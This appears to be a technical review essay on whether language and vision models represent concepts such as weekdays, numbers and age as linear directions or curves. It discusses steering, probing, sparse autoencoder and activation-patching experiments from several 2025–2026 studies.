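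Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the weekday circle is continuous. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly toward Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly toward Wednesday. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in Llama-3.1-8B, with further tests in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

Moving an activation around the circle at layer 2 barely changed a later layer's response near each weekday, but changed it quickly between weekdays. The stable regions extended outward from the center like seven spokes. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, gave a much smoother response, which may explain why earlier work had seen gradual changes.

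They then looked for inputs that land between the weekdays:

- **Time of day.** They combined 22 clock times with each weekday. Of the variation between times, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.
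- **Uncertainty.** A sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation inward along one day's spoke, not around the circle toward the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from web pages, the context shifted all seven weekdays together. With that shared shift removed, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

In a further experiment, they asked the model for a departure time and moved the weekday's representation halfway along the circle to a neighboring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the direction that separates early from late times changed it by one to two hours. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real, but this model doesn't seem to use them to determine the time of day.

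The evidence for discrete weekdays is strong in the setting that Gupta and colleagues studied, though part of the seven-fold pattern comes from the model's tendency to output weekday names. They point out that weekdays are themselves discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous concepts. The question is easier to test with age, which has real values between any two centroids. One could fit a curve through the centroids for even ages and check whether the odd ages fall on it in the right places. For faces, which show no numeral, it would be good evidence of a continuous curve if the odd ages did fall in the right places.

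An age direction could exist even if the embeddings formed discrete clusters. Seven separate clusters can lie in order along a line, and whether an axis ranks inputs by age depends only on where the real inputs project onto it.

### Curves in pieces

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding concepts without labels, but they are built on the assumption that each concept is a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how these autoencoders represent a concept that lies on a curve. Ideally, a curve that occupies three linear dimensions would need only three of the autoencoder's directions, all active for every value of the concept. Alternatively, different directions could each cover a short stretch of the curve, which the researchers call shattering. Dilution is an intermediate case in which many overlapping directions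 are active and no small group of them is enough to capture the curve.

Researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and on average found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a curve well took far more directions than the curve has dimensions. Only the group of directions as a whole preserves the curve's shape. For calendar years, some directions were active in particular decades, while others responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years.

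Bhalla and colleagues show that age is among the concepts arranged along a curve in that layer. Someone who searched an autoencoder for an "age" direction might therefore find one for toddlers, another for people in their thirties, and perhaps one for ages that end in 7. The autoencoder could divide ages this way whether they lie on a curve or a line, so finding these separate directions wouldn't rule out a single direction in the model that orders ages.

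The finding also means that the search by Engels and colleagues could have missed some curves. They grouped directions by cosine similarity, but directions that cover different parts of one curve need not be similar. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped directions by which ones were active together or excluded each other, they recovered known curves for temperature and color more cleanly.

### A dispute about a word

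Much of the disagreement over whether these shapes are "linear" is about definitions. Bhalla and colleagues take the linear representation hypothesis to mean one direction per concept, which excludes curves. Modell calls the same kind of curve compatible with the hypothesis, because linear readouts can still extract functions of the concept's value. Engels and colleagues accept both uses and draw much the same distinction as Olah. Their circles lie within small linear subspaces, but these subspaces have more than one dimension. They report that an early version of their paper helped persuade other researchers of this view.

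Other disagreements are about the model, not the word. One is whether a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday has any meaning in the model. Another is whether the model calculates with the whole circle or with one projection of it.

The wider sense of "linear" is also easy to satisfy. Any seven centroids fit into six dimensions, and the forty centroids for ages 21 to 60 fit into 39, however the network arranges them. Calling the ages linear in this sense is informative only if they fit into far fewer than 39 dimensions. Even then, the ages could lie on a closed loop, and no single direction can put points on a closed loop in order.

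## What happens when activations are moved

So far, the evidence has been about where embeddings lie and what researchers can read from them. Neither shows whether the network does anything with the information. Suppose age runs along a direction v, but the next layer multiplies the activation x by weights W that ignore this direction, so that Wv = 0. Then for any strength α,

$$W(x + \alpha v) = Wx + \alpha Wv = Wx$$

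If no other part of the network uses v either, a probe can recover age perfectly even though v doesn't affect the output. To find out whether v does affect it, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

Adding a vector to an activation shows that later layers respond to it, but a large enough vector can produce an activation that no real input would, and the network's response may have little to do with how it ordinarily uses that direction. Swapping one component of an activation for the same component from another input avoids extreme values, although the combination may still be unnatural. Either test can show that a direction is sufficient to change the output. To show that it is necessary, researchers have to remove it, and even then the network may use a second copy of the information, as Pythia-70m may have done with token length.

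### Steering from one age to another

The most direct test of age comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 909 short arithmetic problems about ages, with answers from 10 to 100. A typical prompt says that Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older, then asks for Bob's age. For each answer, the researchers averaged the activations at the prompt's last token in layer 28 of 32. They kept 64 principal components and joined the 91 averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve passing through all of them in order.

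They built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for every age from 10 to 100 and one for everything else. They averaged the lists for each correct answer and measured the distance between two lists p and q as

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \big\rVert$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the output curve. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlation was only 0.36.

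The 0.999 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighboring ages, so it is nearly proportional to the age gap whenever the steps are about equal. Even two unordered, perpendicular arrangements of 91 ages would produce an almost perfect correlation.

The correlation of 0.36 is more informative. It would be 1 if the activations lay evenly along a straight line and about 0.99 if they lay evenly around a half circle, so the ages in Llama must follow a much more winding path than either. This is strong evidence against a straight line in this layer, but a single direction could still put the ages in order, as the axis of a helix does for the points along it.

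Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the model from one age to another, for example from 36 to 91, in 50 small steps. One route followed the curve and the other went straight between the two centroids. At each step they measured how far the output was from anything the model produces normally, using

$$D = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

where p is the model's output and q is the nearest point on the output curve. They call the sum over all 50 steps the cumulative output energy.

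The energy for ages was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the straight line. The probability moved smoothly through the ages in between along the curve, but jumped between ages that aren't neighbors along the straight line. The sum inside the logarithm is typically about 0.90 per step for the curve and 0.76 for the straight line, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Concept | Distance correlation, curve / straight | Output energy, curve / straight | Reverse test R², found path / straight |
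|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The comparison favors the curve in two ways. First, the curve passes through the centroid of every age, so the researchers were giving the model its own average activation for 37, then for 38, and so on. Two ages picked at random are about 31 years apart on average, so each of the 50 steps typically covers less than a year. The smooth transitions are therefore weak evidence that the curve is meaningful between centroids. Fitting the curve to alternate ages and steering to the ones left out would have been a harder test.

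Second, the researchers overwrote the whole activation on the straight route, but on the curved route they overwrote only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. This could explain some of the difference in energy, although it wouldn't obviously make the output skip ages.

The last column of the table reports a test in the opposite direction. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started on the straight line between two centroids, so nothing in the set-up pulled it toward the activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean that it ended up exactly there. Ages scored 0.47, better than the straight line's 0.24 but well below the other three concepts. Activations some way off the curve can evidently produce much the same answers, so the curve is a good route through the ages but not the only one. (The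 search could adjust only 32 of the 64 components, which may also have held it back.)

How much a curved route helps depends on how far the activation is moved. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, found that the straight and curved routes nearly coincide where the surface is locally flat. It uses the ratio of their lengths to predict where a curved route will help. On the half circle of age groups, the curved route from 20 to 30 is only 3% longer than the straight one, while the curved route from 20 to 60 is 57% longer. Straight steering might therefore work for small increases in age, even if it fails between childhood and old age.

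### Age or arithmetic?

The sums about Alice and Bob don't require any understanding of age. A model that can add 7 and 5 can get the right answer without any information about twelve-year-olds, such as that they go to school. The activation comes from the last position before the answer, close to the end of the network, where it mainly specifies the next token, which is a number.

The smooth transitions between ages might depend on intervening in such a late layer. With weekdays, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim saw sudden changes when they intervened in an early layer and gradual changes when they intervened close to the output.

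Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the expected output in all their language tasks is the concept itself. They leave it to future work to manipulate quantities that a model computes on the way to some other answer. For age, such a test could steer the model's representation of Bob's age from 12 to 70 and then ask how Bob spends a weekday. If the answer changed from school to retirement, the curve would represent something about age.

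A simpler control would replace the ages with apples, so that Alice has 7 and Bob has 5 more. If the centroids for apples lay on the same curve, and moving along it changed Bob's age just as well, the curve would represent numbers rather than ages. Without either test, the result is best read as evidence about how Llama prepares a numerical answer to a question about age. It is even weaker evidence about apparent age in faces or the age of a chatbot's user, where no numeral appears.

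### Order on a line, identity off it

If the curve in Llama is largely a number curve, research on numbers is directly relevant, and some of it seems to favor a single direction. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers using single directions, although its numbers also lie on a curve. It is unclear why a model would need the rest of the curve if a line is enough.

In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) studied a network small enough to analyze completely. The network receives a sequence of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, must output the largest so far. It has to first pick out the largest number, which depends only on the numbers' order by size, and then output that number, which depends on its identity.

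The network gives each number i an embedding Eᵢ with 128 entries. A single attention layer scores earlier numbers by multiplying their embeddings with that of the current number, and it mostly passes on the embedding with the highest score. Now split every embedding into a part along one direction p and a remainder r at right angles to it:

$$E_i = a_i\,p + r_i$$

If c is the current number, m the largest so far and k any other, the lead of m over k is

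$$E_c\cdot(E_m - E_k) = (a_m - a_k)\,a_c + (r_m - r_k)\cdot r_c$$

If a is positive and grows with the number, the first term always favors the larger number. The second term is interference, and as long as it stays smaller than the first, the line alone determines the result of the comparison.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba prove that if comparison were the only task, and training kept the embeddings as short as possible, there would be no remainder. The numbers would lie on a single ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. But this network couldn't then name the numbers, because its readout scores each possible answer by multiplying the embedding by fixed weights, with no constant added. Moving outward along a ray multiplies every score by the same factor, so the same answer always scores highest.

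Identity therefore needs a second component, but not necessarily a curve, since a straight line that misses the origin would also work. The trained network still learned a curved remainder, even when the readout included a constant. The researchers suspect the curve comes from regularities in the data, but they don't fully explain it.

The first principal component of the trained embeddings carried 70% of the variance and rose almost steadily with the number, so the researchers used it as p. They then swapped components between numbers. Suppose the original number is 300, the donor is 800, and a 500 comes later in the sequence:

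- **Swapping the part along p.** The 300 should now rank like an 800, so the network should keep answering 300 even after the 500 appears. This kind of change happened at 40% of the relevant positions. The answer turned into the donor number at fewer than 1%.
- **Swapping the remainder.** The network should now call the number 800 but still rank it like a 300, and so switch to 500 as soon as that appears. The name changed at 92% of the relevant positions and the ranking at fewer than 3%.

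The separation is real, but 40% is far from complete, and the swap along p failed most often for numbers close together. The separation also depends on the architecture. When the researchers replaced the attention scores with ones based on distance, the dominant order direction disappeared. A network that has to compare the values of an ordered concept therefore doesn't necessarily store them along a single line.

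In the same experiment, a linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with p, the direction that the network uses to compare numbers. The two directions are about 78 degrees apart, so a probe can predict a quantity accurately even when its weights don't match the direction that the network uses.

Something similar happens in a full-sized model. When Hindupur and colleagues took activations from a prompt comparing 60 with 10 and patched them into one comparing 3 with 10, Qwen output 3 as the maximum, not 60. The mechanism is different, because Qwen computes the position of the maximum and then gets the number from the prompt, so the patch changed only the position. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the directions are necessary, since Qwen may be able to reach the same answer in other ways.

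Both results can therefore be true of age. In the half-circle example, the 20-year-olds are at (−1, 0), the 40-year-olds at (0, 1) and the 60-year-olds at (1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line from 20 to 60 is (0, 0). If a later layer uses only the horizontal position to compare ages, this point works just as well as the one for 40. If the layer has to identify the exact age, the point lacks the vertical component that distinguishes 40, so the answer may jump to something else. The sums about Alice and Bob require an exact age, so moving activations along a straight line should fail on them.

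If this account is right, moving Bob's activation along an order direction in Llama should change the answer to "Who is older?" and leave the answer to "How old is Bob?" mostly unchanged. Neither study tested this. If both answers changed, or neither did, the division of labor in the small network wouldn't carry over to age.

### Gorillas

In vision, the closest thing to a test of age is in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a DINOv3 model further trained to recognize individual gorillas in camera-trap images, without labels for sex or age. They fitted linear probes to its activations and tested them on gorillas that neither the probes nor the model had seen in training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 for male versus female and 0.89 for adult versus non-adult.

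To find out whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added them to the activations in a middle layer and looked at which other gorillas the model then ranked as most similar. They counted a "flip" when the closest match changed from the same sex to the opposite one. They called the final embedding degraded if it was no longer near those of real photographs.

Pushing along the sex direction flipped 24% of the images and degraded fewer than 1%, while random directions of the same length flipped fewer than 4%. Age had almost the same probe score as sex, but pushing along the age direction worked less well and had a substantial effect only once many embeddings had degraded.

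Age may still shape the embedding strongly despite this result. Nolting and colleagues found that embeddings of gorillas with the same age label cluster more tightly than those of gorillas of the same sex, so pushing an embedding out of its cluster tends to leave it in empty space. That would make it hard to change the age an embedding represents by moving it in a straight line.

The choice of direction may also have contributed. The researchers steered along the weights of a logistic regression, which is a readout direction. In language models, Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison at ten depths and found that, in 59 of 60 cases, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best readout direction was. Steering the gorilla model along the difference between its average embeddings for adults and non-adults would be an easy check.

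The age probe provides some evidence of order. It learned only two labels, but its scores put infants and silverbacks (mature males) at opposite ends, with adolescents, juveniles and young adult males near the boundary. The intermediate star ratings of Amazon reviews also fell roughly in the middle without labels of their own.

### Faces that the model recognizes

Human faces add a further complication because multimodal language models may recognize the person in a photograph and recall their age. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) calls this the identity shortcut. In its example, Gemma 3 estimates an age of 50 from a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32. The estimate is close to Smith's age when the model's training data ended. Adding heavy noise to the photograph doesn't change the estimate, but it changes the estimate for an unknown person from 25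 to 60.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared each model's estimates with those of the specialized age estimator MiVOLO, which probably saw few celebrities in training. Gemma 3 and MiVOLO differed by an average of 4.39 years on randomly chosen photographs and 5.55 years on celebrities whom Gemma 3 could name, so recognition accounts for about 1.2 years. It accounts for about 1.5 years for Gemini 3 Flash and under half a year for three other models. Qwen 3.5 showed no difference, which the researchers think is because it takes the shortcut on every celebrity photograph, even when it gets the name wrong.

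The researchers reduced the effect by steering. They collected activations from the first half of the network for people the model knew and people it didn't, then moved new activations toward those for unknown people. This lowered the average error in estimated age by 10.8% across models and datasets, and by 25.3% in the best case. Errors also fell for unknown people, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the models sometimes mistake strangers for celebrities.

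In this experiment, an intervention that did not target age changed the model's age estimates. Changing the stated age therefore does not prove that a vector is an age direction, because the vector might affect which person the model recognizes. Recognition could mislead probes too, since celebrity photographs are common in age research and a direction fitted to them might partly track how old famous people are now. Testing the direction on photographs of the same unknown person at different ages would avoid this problem.

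### One vector, four effects

The same direction can have unrelated effects at different strengths, although steering experiments usually assume that its meaning stays the same. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. For example, it might make responses negative in tone at one strength and do something unrelated at another. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward a third, unrelated task.

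The two experiments contradict scaling and addition, the two properties that Olah considers central to linearity. These results are possible because later layers are nonlinear. As a vector gets longer, it switches on more neurons, which can cancel the effect of the neurons that were already on.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors, and nothing suggests that the model itself uses them. A direction made by subtracting the average activation for young people from the average for old people is arguably more natural. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Hewitt also thinks that anyone who considers the distinction important should define "natural" precisely enough to exclude the counterexamples.

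The objection still seems right about age. An age direction need not behave strangely just because some other directions do, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But showing that a vector makes a model's output older at one strength is no longer enough to establish how the whole direction behaves. The vector should also make the output older still at twice the strength and younger when reversed, without changing it in other respects. Testing this takes only a few more runs and would also reveal the skipped ages that Wurgaft and colleagues saw.

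### Does steering have to be right to be useful?

Steering can work well in practice even if concepts are only approximately linear, as Hewitt acknowledges. For example, Sadeghi and Becker asked three language models 4,000 factual questions, sampled several answers to each, and sorted the wrong answers by how consistently a model repeated them. They then steered the models toward the concept "unknown" by adding a mean difference to their activations. The models declined to answer 18–44 percentage points more often on questions where their errors had been inconsistent, but only 2–5 points more often where their errors had been consistent. Steering made the models more cautious but rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

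The main weakness of steering is its unreliability. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference steering on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. It worked on average for many behaviors, but its effect varied from one question to the next. Steering was more likely to work when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

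Both are easy to compute for age before steering. On the half circle, the direction of aging turns as people get older, so pairs from different parts of life would agree poorly. Braun's result suggests that a single age vector would then be unreliable. It might still work for coarse steering, as in the experiment that steered Llama-3.2-3B toward its user's age group.

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of linear and curved representations for steering. It tests ten methods on four language models, using six concepts that have many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method finds a shape in the activations, such as a line, a flat subspace or a curve. The researchers mixed random points from that shape into the model's activations while it answered an unrelated prompt, and another language model graded the output from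 0 to 2. Output scores higher if it mentions the concept, covers many of its values, reads fluently and still follows the prompt.

In Gemma-3-1B, flat subspaces centered on the concept's average activation scored 1.54 to 1.59, and the two single directions scored 1.04 and 0.68. Most of the advantage came from the centering, because random points scattered in every direction around the average, with no subspace, scored 1.39. However, this method did much worse in the other three models.

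These results don't rule out that age lies along a single direction. The single directions in this benchmark separate text that mentions a concept from text that doesn't, so a direction for age would separate text that mentions an age from text that doesn't, rather than run from young to old. These directions also pass through the origin, whereas a line of ages could lie anywhere. The centered subspaces include lines that don't pass through the origin, and their scores changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions.

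The researchers tested curves only on days of the week, using the spline method of Wurgaft and colleagues. In Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, the highest of any method. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.71, slightly below the flat subspaces at 1.75–1.81. Fitting the curve without some of the days lowered its score by only 0.02–0.09 in the three larger models, which is some evidence that it generalizes to missing values.

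In the larger models, asking the model to mention the concept beat most of the methods, with scores of 1.80–1.87 for days. Someone who only wants a chatbot to write for older readers should probably start with a prompt.
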